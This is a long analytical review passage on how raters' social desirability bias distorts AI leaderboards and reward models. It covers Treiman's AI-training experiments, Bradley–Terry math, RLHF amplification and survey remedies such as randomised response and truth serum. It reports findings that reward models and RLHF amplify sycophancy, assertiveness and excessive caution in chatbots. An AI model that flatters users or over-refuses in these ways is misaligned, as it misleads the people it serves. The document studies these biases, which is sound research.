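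In the first experiment, 213 participants from Prolific each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told about half of the participants that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. The others heard nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $1 to $3. The two groups accepted the higher offers about equally often.

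These participants may only have wanted better offers for themselves in the later session. In the second experiment, with about 335 people, the researchers tested this by telling a third group that only other people would meet the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who expected to meet the AI, and both groups rejected them more often than people who heard nothing about training did.

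The test statistics reported by Treiman and colleagues imply that training an AI reduced acceptance of unfair offers by about 0.4 standard deviations in their first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in their second. For a similar choice in the demand experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, the gap between the "high" and "low" groups was 0.28 standard deviations when the researchers stated what they expected and 0.75 when they asked for a favour. People therefore seem to have been affected more by knowing that their choices would train an AI than by knowing what a researcher expected. The comparison is rough because Treiman and colleagues averaged many decisions per person, which reduces random variation and makes the same change look larger in standard deviations.

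The participants gave up little money by rejecting offers. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, which had a 1 in 24 chance, so the expected cost was about 0.6 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might put their own earnings first if more money were at stake.

The design also does not rule out social desirability bias. In every round, participants who were training the AI saw a picture of a webcam, with a message saying that the AI would learn from the offer. The others saw no webcam. The picture was meant only as a reminder, but it may have made people feel watched, which would give them a reason to look principled. These two experiments can't separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of knowing that an AI was learning.

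*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from WashU, the researchers' university. People again gave up money to enforce fair splits when they thought they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it.

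The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one earlier kept behaving the same way. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. Participants may also have wanted to be consistent, or thinking about what an AI should learn may have changed their view of what is fair. Deliberately false answers meant to influence the AI are a less plausible explanation, because participants no longer had a reason to give them.

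The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool told WashU that the experiments may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, examined this possibility in three further experiments, in which the AI would instead learn to respond to offers that the participants or other people would make in a later session. Participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting low offers would have earned the most money for them and for the later proposers. They would have been paid at once, and the AI would have learned to accept low offers too.

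Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI, which agrees with Kool's remark. But someone who had deliberated and cared more about fairness than money would have made the same choices. The rejections therefore show that people weren't maximising their earnings, but not necessarily that they didn't deliberate.

### A distorted preference or a view about AI

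Treiman and colleagues treat the change in behaviour as a problem for developers, who assume that people's choices during training reflect their ordinary preferences. Suppose 50% of people normally accept a $3 offer, but only 35% accept it when they think they are training an AI. A model trained on the second set of choices will underestimate how often people accept the offer in everyday life. Similarly, a user who enjoys flattery might click thumbs-down because they don't think a chatbot should flatter people. A developer who relies on that rating to predict how much users will enjoy flattering answers would guess too low.

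But the person may be sincerely answering a different question. Someone whose choices train an AI decides whether to take the $3, as in an ordinary game, but also whether an AI should make offers like that. They can want the money and still think the AI should offer more, just as a smoker can support a ban on cigarette advertising.

Many safety ratings are meant to record how raters think an AI should behave. Coyne gives an example of a direct question about this: "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" A rater who reported only their own enjoyment would have misunderstood the task. The Treiman experiments did not ask participants any such question, so we don't know whether they had this question or another in mind.

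Sincerity is a more convincing explanation for the people who trained an AI that only others would meet, since they gained nothing by it. It also fits the persistence of the behaviour. The small stakes and the webcam picture count against it, because people had little to lose by looking principled and the picture gave them a reason to do so. People can also feign views about how AI should behave. Someone who says that a chatbot should never tell crude jokes may believe it or may only want others to think so.

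A sincere view about AI can also lead to an insincere rating. Suppose three raters score an answer from 1 to 7 and the developer trains the model on the average. One rater thinks the answer deserves a 5 but expects the other two to give it a 3 and a 4. Giving it a 7 instead of a 5 would raise the average from 4 to about 4.7, closer to the score the rater thinks the model should learn. The rater sincerely wants the model to treat this as a good answer, but the 7 overstates how good they think it is.

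People who want to influence a model don't always want it to be fair. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to be racist and sexist, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Their behavior doesn't show what they wanted from a chatbot in everyday life.

Contractors generally know that they are producing training data, so their ratings may always include some view about how an AI should behave. Ordinary users are sometimes told about training too. For example, OpenAI alerted people who switched to InstructGPT on its test site that it might train future models on their prompts. But someone who clicks a thumbs icon in the middle of a conversation may not be thinking about training at all. Ratings from the two groups could therefore differ even if everyone is candid.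 None of the experiments by Treiman and colleagues used chatbot answers, so the size of any such difference is unknown. It could be larger than in the ultimatum game, because raters usually don't lose money by marking down an enjoyable answer on principle.

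## What distorted ratings do to rankings and trained models

Leaderboards and reward models depend on human ratings, so response bias in those ratings ends up in their scores. If raters score one company's chatbot or one style of answer too generously, a worse model can rank above a better one.

### Adding response bias to the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models also turns votes between chatbots into a ranking. An analyst looks for a strength s for each chatbot that makes the formula fit the recorded wins and losses as closely as possible:

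P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B).

Now suppose that response bias adds an amount b to each chatbot's apparent strength. The votes then follow

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + b_A − b_B).

If raters are equally polite to both chatbots, b_A and b_B are equal and cancel out. If raters favour A's developer, b_A is larger and the difference remains. The published score is the sum of s_A and b_A, and the votes alone can't be used to separate them because the two always occur together.

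Raters can also overstate how much they like a feature of the text, such as caution. Let c be the size of this overstatement and f be how cautious an answer is. When raters compare answers A and B, the bias is c(f_A − f_B), which is zero if the answers are equally cautious and grows with the difference between them. Hiding the chatbots' names doesn't remove this bias, because raters can still see how cautious each answer is.

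The formula is only an approximation. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

### The Bangalore phones on a chess-style scale

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to a scale like the one for chess players. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, use the following version for votes on Compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government:

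rating = 1000 + 400 × s / ln 10.

A model that leads another by 400 points is favored ten to one in a vote between them. With a lead of 100 points, it should win about 64% of votes.

In the Bangalore study by Dell and colleagues, 103 people preferred the interviewer's phone and 41 preferred the other, although the clips were identical. Two identical products have the same strength, so the whole gap comes from the interviewer's claim that one player was hers. On the chess-style scale it is

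400 × log₁₀(103 / 41) ≈ 160 points.

This leaves out the 56 people who saw no difference. Counting each of them as half a vote for each phone reduces the gap to 111 points. The gap also varies between groups, from 94 points for students who met the local interviewer to 280 for drivers who met the foreign one.

These figures illustrate the size of the effect but do not estimate the error in any real leaderboard. Arena's voters compare anonymous chatbots, and no developer is present whom they might want to please.

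### How a majority can disappear

Suppose that 60% of raters privately prefer a direct answer to a medical question, and 40% prefer a cautious one that mostly recommends seeing a doctor. A fifth of those who prefer the direct answer report the opposite because the cautious one looks more responsible. That switches 12 of every 100 votes, leaving the direct answer with 48 and the cautious one with 52. On the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players, the direct answer would lead by about 70 points if everyone reported their real preference, but it trails by about 14.

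More raters make the developer more confident in the wrong result. With 100 raters, the standard error of the vote share is 5 percentage points, so a sensible developer would treat a 52% share as a tie. With 10,000 raters, the standard error is 0.5 points, so the same share is four standard errors from a tie.

In general, if a share p of raters privately prefer the direct answer and a share m of those people misreport, the verdict flips when

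p(1 − m) < 1/2, or m > 1 − 1/(2p).

To reverse a 60% majority, m has to exceed about 17%. The threshold is about 9% for a 55% majority and 37.5% for an 80% majority, so misreporting is most likely to change the result when opinion is nearly even. Real rankings can also depend on very few votes, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports.

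The example assumes that raters misreport their preferences in only one direction. If a fifth of those who prefer the cautious answer also misreported, the direct answer would get 48 + 8 = 56 votes and still win. The figure of a fifth is invented, because nobody seems to have measured how many raters misreport in either direction.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that choices in the PRISM and MultiPref datasets favoured polite and less harmful answers, whereas votes from public arenas did not. This fits the idea that an audience makes raters favour caution, because anonymous visitors have less reason to look responsible than recruited raters do. But the prompts differed too. PRISM was designed to include many conversations about values and controversial subjects, where politeness and harm probably matter more.

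### What style control can remove

Leaderboards already correct for some features of the text. Arena's style control adjusts for features such as length and formatting by adding terms like c(f_A − f_B) to the formula. It has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) says style control is meant to estimate what people would prefer if every model had the same style.

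Zilinskas and colleagues applied a broader version of this adjustment to 127,092 votes on 116 models. After they accounted for length, vocabulary and other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which is worth about 18 points. The full adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, which used a lot of formatting, fell 48 places.

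It is unclear whether the adjusted ranking is better. Voters may reward bold text because it looks impressive or because it makes an answer easier to use. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured ability more accurately, so they recommend publishing the two side by side.

An analyst could try to correct for caution by adding a term for cautious wording, but its coefficient would combine raters' sincere liking for caution with any exaggeration of that liking. Subtracting the term would remove both.

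### From ratings to a reward model to a chatbot

The data for a reward model contain raters' choices, but not the reasons for them. From the votes in the medical example, a reward model would learn

r(cautious) − r(direct) = ln(52 / 48) ≈ 0.08.

Candid votes would have produced log-odds of ln(40 / 60), or about −0.41. If raters misreport in the same way on many prompts, the simplest pattern that fits the data is that cautious wording gets a higher score. The reward model can then apply this pattern to prompts that no rater has seen.

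Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens next. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained chatbot gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

π(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y)),

where π(y | x) is the probability before training. The number β measures how hard training pushes for reward, and it rises as the developer relaxes the penalty for drifting from the starting point.

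Suppose the chatbot in the medical example could give only those two answers and initially gave each equally often. Training would change the odds of the cautious answer to (52/48)^β. The chatbot would then give the cautious answer 69% of the time with β = 10, and 98% of the time with β = 50. If the ratings had been candid, it would give that answer only 2% of the time with β = 10. These values of β are arbitrary, but the example shows how training can turn a narrow majority among raters into nearly uniform behaviour.

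Training can amplify a habit only if the chatbot sometimes shows it and answers with that habit are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. When training optimizes strongly for high scores, the highest-scoring answers have the most influence, so a few cautious answers with exceptionally high scores can make the chatbot more cautious even if direct answers score higher on average.

Developers may not notice the problem, because they often test a reward model by how well it predicts choices left out of its training data. If those choices come from the same raters, a reward model that has learned their bias will do better on the test than one that hasn't.

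The test can also miss large errors. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of human choices after swapping some labels at random. Swapping 10% of them reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But in a small model, swapping about 16% halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers, and in a larger model, swapping about 33% did the same. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps removed nearly everything the models had learned, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

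Wu's random swaps mainly weakened the signal, because they didn't favour any kind of answer. Social desirability bias would push many labels in the same direction, and a reward model could learn that bias as if it were a real preference.

Training and testing with the same kind of rating can also make a model look better than it is. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, trained one reward model on scores and another on pairwise comparisons, then used each to select a chatbot's best answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained model by 5.3. When people gave scores, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. The training labels came from GPT-3.5, so the study is evidence about the effect of rating format, not about how candid human raters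 are.

### Confident and agreeable answers

Studies of real ratings have found that people reward confidence and agreement, and that reward models often do too.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either assertively or hesitantly. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality, marked errors and rated assertiveness. Quality scores and assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers checked some of the answers and found that crowdworkers were more likely to miss factual errors in assertive ones. Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the hesitant answers.

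Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, since the models also differed in other ways.

They also found that refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores more than any other error. This seems to contradict the idea that raters overrate caution, but the requests were for things like news summaries and product descriptions, where approving a refusal would not have made a rater look responsible.

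Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters in the preference data mentioned earlier favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. When the researchers used the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, to select answers, one kind of sycophancy increased but others decreased. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before RLHF began, so human ratings can't be the only cause.

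More recent reward models still show both biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

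Removing one bias can create another. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalised long answers, apparently because developers had tried to remove a preference for length from the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting a single bias redirects training towards others.

Shapira and colleagues tested for sycophancy with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of several responses, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training on these reward models could therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on many questions,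 even though the models scored corrections higher on most.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models exaggerate the biases in their training data. The better evidence comes from tests of jargon and vagueness, where reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that both judged. In the flattery test, reward models chose the flattering answers about as often as people did. The evidence on lists is weaker. When only one of two answers in the training data used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, while reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time in pairs the researchers had created for the test. Comparing these figures is misleading because people also strongly preferred lists in the created pairs.

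### Sincere liking, error or misreporting

None of these studies shows that raters hid their opinions, because a rater misled by a confident tone is still candid. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that tired or careless raters may also satisfice by assuming that longer answers are better.

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters prefer agreement. Raters may share the user's mistaken belief, or they may favour an answer that feels supportive or "face-saving" even if they don't share that belief. In the second case, a rater may sincerely think the kinder answer is better rather than choose it out of politeness.

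A gap between what people say they value and what they reward doesn't prove misreporting either. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared stated priorities with ratings for 1,396 PRISM participants and 29,347 chatbot responses. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as closely related to ratings as text measures of the qualities participants had said mattered, such as factuality. However, participants who gave a quality high priority did favour models that other people considered strong on it, which suggests they weren't just claiming to value it because it sounds respectable. Chen and colleagues think that people judge such qualities by their overall impression, which the text measures captured poorly.

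Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal what they really prefer. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify each choice, but sometimes presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They didn't object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the swapping afterwards. They may have worked it out later, or noticed at the time and been too polite to say so.

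### The missing link to trained models

No published study seems to have traced raters' social desirability bias into a trained model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk come closest, but their hypothesis about how raters' circumstances could affect a chatbot concerns strain, and they offer only a plan for testing it. Ghafouri and colleagues measured flipped harm verdicts but did not train a model on them. Research on strategic raters considers people who give false feedback to steer the model. One such paper, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that earlier work on RLHF with conflicting preferences assumes truthful feedback.

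Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, applies the term "social desirability bias" to the errors of three small language models that label tweets. One missed 73% of offensive tweets, while another wrongly marked 60% of non-hateful tweets as hateful. If human raters' wish to look responsible had biased all three in the same way, the models should have erred in the same direction on harmful language. All three models underestimated opposition to abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points and overused the neutral label. Kotte did not trace the errors to human ratings.

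Researchers could test the link by extending the experiment proposed earlier, in which a random half of the raters expect a named reviewer to see their ratings. They would train several reward models on each half's ratings. If the models trained on ratings from the half expecting review consistently gave cautious answers higher scores than the other models did, that expectation would be the likely cause.

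## Ways to get candid ratings

Survey researchers have worked on most of these biases for decades, and developers could borrow many of their remedies. But a remedy helps only if it addresses the cause of the bias. For example, hiding a developer's name doesn't stop raters from trying to look responsible.

| Cause of the bias | Remedy | What the remedy leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Brand expectations | Blind evaluation | Liking for a recognisable style |
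| Fear of being judged | Anonymous forms, randomised response, list experiments | Flattering self-deception |
| Wish to please the developer | An independent body collects the ratings | Wish to please that body |
| Cues about the expected result | Neutral wording | Raters' own guesses |
| One option looks more respectable | Choices between equally respectable options | Uncertainty about how the two kinds of option compare |
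| Pay that rewards agreement | Bayesian truth serum | Collusion and confusion about the rules |

### Hiding the model and the rater

Blind evaluation works only if raters can't recognise a model by its style. People may not be very good at identifying writers this way. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), people correctly guessed who wrote anonymous research papers 11% of the time, while a language model was right 42% of the time. Chatbot raters may do better, because they have only a few likely companies to choose from and regular users know how their own chatbot usually writes.

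Hiding model names is a weak precaution when the rater is also a model, because it can often tell which company's model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frontier models need only one text*, using stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of the others.

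A developer can check whether blinding has worked by asking raters afterwards which of two companies wrote an answer. If 60% are right, perhaps 20% recognised the style and the other 80% guessed, half of them correctly. If recognising a favourite brand adds half a point to a score, the average score would then be only 0.1 points too high.

Raters may also need to hide their own identity. The survey experiments described earlier suggest that people answer more candidly on a web form than to an interviewer, though some bias remains. But raters have to believe that the form is anonymous, which is hard for a contractor who logs in to get paid. The platform could keep the names and give the developer only a random code for each rater, which would still let the developer look for careless or inconsistent raters.

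Written comments can reveal who a rater is. Desai and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 identify who wrote each of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, yet the model named the right person for 55% of the reviews. Most crowdworkers are probably safer than these reviewers, because success depended on how much a person had published. For reviewers whom Opus 5.5 reported not knowing at all, it was right less than 2% of the time. A developer who hires doctors or scientists as raters should be more careful about promising anonymity if the form asks for comments.

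Raters should feel less desire to please the developer if an independent body collects the ratings. The benefit is probably largest in face-to-face studies, since the interviewer's claim strongly affected people in Bangalore. In online surveys, a sponsor's name made little difference, so there may be less bias to remove. Raters also need to know about the arrangement, because those who assume the developer will see their scores have the same reason to be kind.

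Neutral wording is easy to use. The instructions can leave out which version is new and what the developer hopes to find, and a balance of positively and negatively worded items can offset a tendency to agree. Researchers can also ask about practice instead of principle. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025), a survey of 214 university teachers who had used AI at work, avoided questions such as "Is AI necessary?" because they invite respectable or cautious answers. The survey doesn't show how much bias this prevented. When some cues are unavoidable, researchers can use demand bounds to estimate how much those cues might affect ratings.

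### Choices that don't make the rater look bad

If two options are equally respectable, a rater can't look better by choosing one over the other. Psychologists use this idea in personality tests by asking respondents whether "I work hard" or "I am kind" describes them better, because respondents could claim both if they rated each statement separately.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested two questionnaire formats on nine language models. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities and answered the questionnaire twice, once honestly and once with instructions to make a good impression. In one format the models rated 60 statements one at a time, and in the other they compared the same statements in 30 pairs, matched for how desirable they sounded.

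The instruction to impress significantly shifted all 45 averages (five traits for each of nine models) in the desirable direction with single statements, but only four with matched pairs. The pairs measured the invented personalities somewhat less accurately, perhaps partly because they produced half as many answers. Okada and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which forced choice also reduced faking by people.

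A developer collecting chatbot ratings could ask raters to choose between two crude jokes, so that a rater who wants to seem decent gains nothing by picking either one. But these votes don't show whether people prefer crude jokes to clean ones. The Bradley–Terry model can rank the crude jokes and the clean jokes separately, but it can't place both groups on a common scale without comparisons between them.

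In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options that differ in several randomly chosen ways at once, which hides the reason for each choice. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, describes one in which Americans saw pairs of fictional immigrants and chose one from each pair. The immigrants varied in nine respects, including sex, education and job experience. Someone who preferred men could choose them without making that preference obvious, because the two immigrants usually differed in other ways too.

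A developer could similarly vary the caution, length and tone of chatbot answers, then estimate the average effect of caution on raters' choices. A rater who picks the less cautious answer can tell themselves, or a reviewer, that they chose it because it was clearer. This excuse is weaker if the less cautious answer is obviously offensive, or if raters realise that the developer wants to study caution.

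Developers can also ask raters what other people would think of an output. A rater who enjoys a crude joke may be reluctant to say so, but willing to predict that most people would laugh. The students who reported much less AI use for themselves than for their peers may have been more candid about others.

Raters who are asked to predict other people's judgements don't know what others think. A rater who believes that most people are prudish will predict disapproval, so the developer will learn what raters think the norm is instead of their private judgements. Predictions about others are therefore more useful alongside a rater's own answer than as a replacement for it.

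### Randomised response

In randomised response, a technique the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, chance determines some of the answers, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is truthful. A developer could use a simple version to measure how often raters misreport, by asking, "Have you ever marked an answer as harmful when you thought it was harmless?" Before answering, each rater privately tosses a coin twice. Anyone who gets two heads must say yes, and everyone else answers truthfully.

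Let p be the chance that a rater has to answer truthfully, π the true share of raters who have done it, and λ the share who say yes. Then

λ = pπ + (1 − p), so π = (λ − (1 − p)) / p.

Here three-quarters of raters answer truthfully and a quarter must say yes. If 55% say yes, the true share of yes answers is (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 40%.

The forced answers add noise. With n raters, the variance of the estimate is λ(1 − λ) / (np²), which comes to 0.44/n in this example. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the variance would be 0.4 × 0.6 / n, or 0.24/n. Randomised response therefore needs about 1.8 times as many raters for the same precision.

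Randomised response is often worth using despite the extra noise it adds. With 1,000 raters, the noise adds about as much error as a bias of 1.4 percentage points in the answers to a direct question. If the wish to look good would shift direct answers by more than that, randomised response gives the better estimate. With 100 raters, the bias would have to exceed about 4.5 points.

The method fails if people ignore the rules. Suppose a fifth of the raters who get two heads say no instead of the required yes, because they don't want to seem guilty. The share saying yes falls to 50%, and the formula gives 33% instead of 40%. In this version, a "no" also reveals a rater's real answer, since the rules never require anyone to say it.

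EGAP describes a version of randomized response in which either answer could be the result of chance. Researchers in Nigeria used it to ask people whether they had known any militants during a conflict. Each person rolled a die while the interviewer looked away, said no after a 1 and yes after a 6, and answered truthfully after any other number. Even so, people may not trust that their answers are private.

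AI researchers have used randomised response mainly to protect raters' privacy. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023), the learner receives preference labels with random noise already added. For two possible labels, the standard method keeps the true one with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, it keeps 73% of the labels and flips the rest. A reward model can still learn from such labels because it combines many of them and the flip rate is known. But the unavoidable extra error grows in proportion to 1 / (e^ε − 1), so reducing ε from 1 to 0.5 makes that error about 2.6 times as large.

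Raters who contribute many labels are harder to protect. If a rater says yes to 90 of 100 similar jokes, coin flips can't plausibly account for every yes. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) finds that randomised response loses much of its accuracy when it must protect all of a rater's labels. Rating scales cause another problem. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) points out that randomised response treats all wrong labels alike, so a true 4 is as likely to become a 1 as a 5.

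None of this work tests whether raters become more candid. In the 2026 paper, the noise is added after people answer, which protects them if the data leak but doesn't hide their answers from whoever collects them. Randomised response can reduce social desirability bias only if raters know about the noise when they answer and trust it.

### List experiments

List experiments, such as the one about AI use on Prolific, hide a sensitive answer in a count. People report only how many statements on a list apply to them. Everyone gets the same harmless statements, and a random half also get a sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies.

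EGAP gives a well-known example from 1997. Americans heard a list of things that sometimes make people angry, such as higher petrol taxes and athletes' million-dollar contracts, and said how many upset them. The average was 1.95 items, compared with 2.37 among people whose list also included a black family moving in next door. The difference of 0.42 suggests that the family moving in would have upset 42% of respondents.

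A developer could give raters a list of statements such as "I have rated answers on a phone" and "I have looked up a fact before rating". Half the raters would also see "I have given a refusal a higher score than I thought it deserved". Comparing the two halves would give a first estimate of how many raters knowingly misreport.

When people report only how many statements on a list apply to them, the count still reveals their answer to the sensitive statement if all or none apply. Researchers therefore mix statements that are true of many people with statements that are true of few. Sehgal and colleagues did this in their survey about AI use. They also used a double list, in which everyone answers two lists and the sensitive statement appears in one of them.

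Even with this improvement, the list experiment was less precise than the direct question. The 504 workers who answered the direct question gave an estimate with a 95% confidence interval of 8.7% to 14.3%, while the 1,996 who answered the lists gave one of 9.7% to 18.7%. By that comparison, the lists would need about ten times as many people to be equally precise. A three-point gap between direct and indirect answers, as in that survey, could therefore easily be chance.

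*Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) notes that people may still misreport their count, and that the sensitive statement may change how they respond to the harmless ones. If "I have given a dishonest rating" makes raters suspicious of the whole list, the difference between the groups no longer measures the share of raters who have given one. Raters who have deceived themselves about their honesty will also leave the statement out of their count.

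Randomised response and list experiments give estimates for a group of raters, not a trustworthy label for an individual output. Randomised response would need about 170 raters to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share of raters who consider one answer harmful. A list experiment like the one about AI use would need more than 400. Training data may include only one or a few ratings per answer, so the methods are better suited to an occasional audit, which can show a developer how biased a batch of ordinary ratings is likely to be.

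### A payment that favours unpopular truths

Paying raters for agreeing with each other encourages them to guess the majority view. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. A rater with an unusual opinion can then earn more by giving it than by repeating the majority view.

Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of raters will give each possible answer. Let x_j be the actual share who give answer j, and y_j the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it. A rater who gives answer k and predicts a share p_j for each answer scores

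ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j).

The first part rewards an answer for being surprisingly common. The second part penalises bad predictions and is zero when they are exactly right. (A developer can weight the second part differently.)

Suppose raters honestly say whether a crude joke is funny. Those who find it funny expect 50% of raters to find it funny, while those who don't expect only 20% to. In fact, 40% find it funny. The geometric means of the predictions are about 29% for "funny" and 66% for "not funny".

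| | Raters who say "funny" | Raters who say "not funny" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 40% | 60% |
| Score for the answer | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.31 | −0.20 |

Raters in the minority do better here because their answer was more common than people expected. An ordinary bonus for matching the majority would have paid them to hide their opinion.

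The argument for honesty assumes that raters treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who laughs has reason to think that others will laugh too, and that people who didn't laugh will underestimate how many did. They therefore expect "funny" to be surprisingly common. Someone who doesn't laugh can reason the same way about "not funny". Honesty maximises the expected score but can still lose on a particular question. In this example, the raters who didn't laugh were wrong to expect "not funny" to be surprisingly common, so they would have scored more by lying.

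Even this guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Raters must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and those who share an opinion must draw the same conclusions from that opinion. Raters must also expect everyone else to be honest, and the group must be large. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that real respondents often start with very different beliefs. Such differences seem likely on projects that recruit raters from several countries.

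Honesty also isn't the only stable outcome. If every rater says the joke isn't funny and predicts that everyone else will say so, they all score zero. Scores always add up to zero, so the average is the same when everyone is honest, and raters as a group lose nothing by giving the respectable answer. The truth serum doesn't hide anyone's answer either, so a contractor who fears a reviewer will be candid only if the expected bonus outweighs the risk of looking bad.

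### Tests of the truth serum on people

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment schemes of this kind and found little good evidence that they work. One reason is that most are too complicated to explain to participants. Researchers who test the truth serum usually just tell people that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and compares it with the bogus pipeline, in which psychologists pretend to connect people to a lie detector.

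Telling people that the truth will earn them the most seems to make them more honest. In one study, participants said how much of their earnings they would donate. Those who only had to state an amount offered 77%, whereas those who had to pay gave 44%. A third group didn't have to pay but was told that the truth would earn the most, and offered 47%. The message thus removed about nine-tenths of the exaggeration.

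Telling people that honesty paid worked less well in another study, where students voted on whether their group should donate to a public good. When the vote was hypothetical, 81% were in favour, and this fell to 66% among students told that honesty paid. When the money was real, only 40% were in favour. Warning students about the bias worked just as well as the honesty message. The honesty message made a difference only to women and to people new to such studies, which is discouraging for developers who use experienced raters.

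In the study closest to chatbot rating, laypeople judged the quality of online content. They were more accurate when told that honest answers would earn them money than when rewarded for accuracy. But in a survey about health, well-being and language skills, the message and payment did not change ordinary answers and only made people slightly less likely to leave a preselected answer in place.

These results show the effect of promising raters that they will earn the most by being honest. A company can't guarantee this because it depends on what other raters do, so the promise may be false. Lehmann warns that people may stop trusting such statements once they notice.

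One experiment left out the promise. People said which names they recognised from a list that included made-up ones, and saw their truth-serum score after each answer. They claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up names as the survey went on. This suggests people can learn from the scores alone, at least when a false claim is easy to avoid.

Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's. In one test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played many rounds of a simple game that showed them the possible earnings. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than the truth, while people who received a fixed sum were more honest. Peer prediction might work better in a real rating project, because the game made coordination unusually easy and honesty required no effort.

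### Proposed uses in AI feedback

Researchers have adapted these schemes to the kinds of data that developers collect. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) designs payments for pairwise comparisons so that no rater gains by lying if the others are honest. Raters also earn at least as much when they are all honest as when they all follow any other rule, but they earn just as much if they all report the opposite of what they think.

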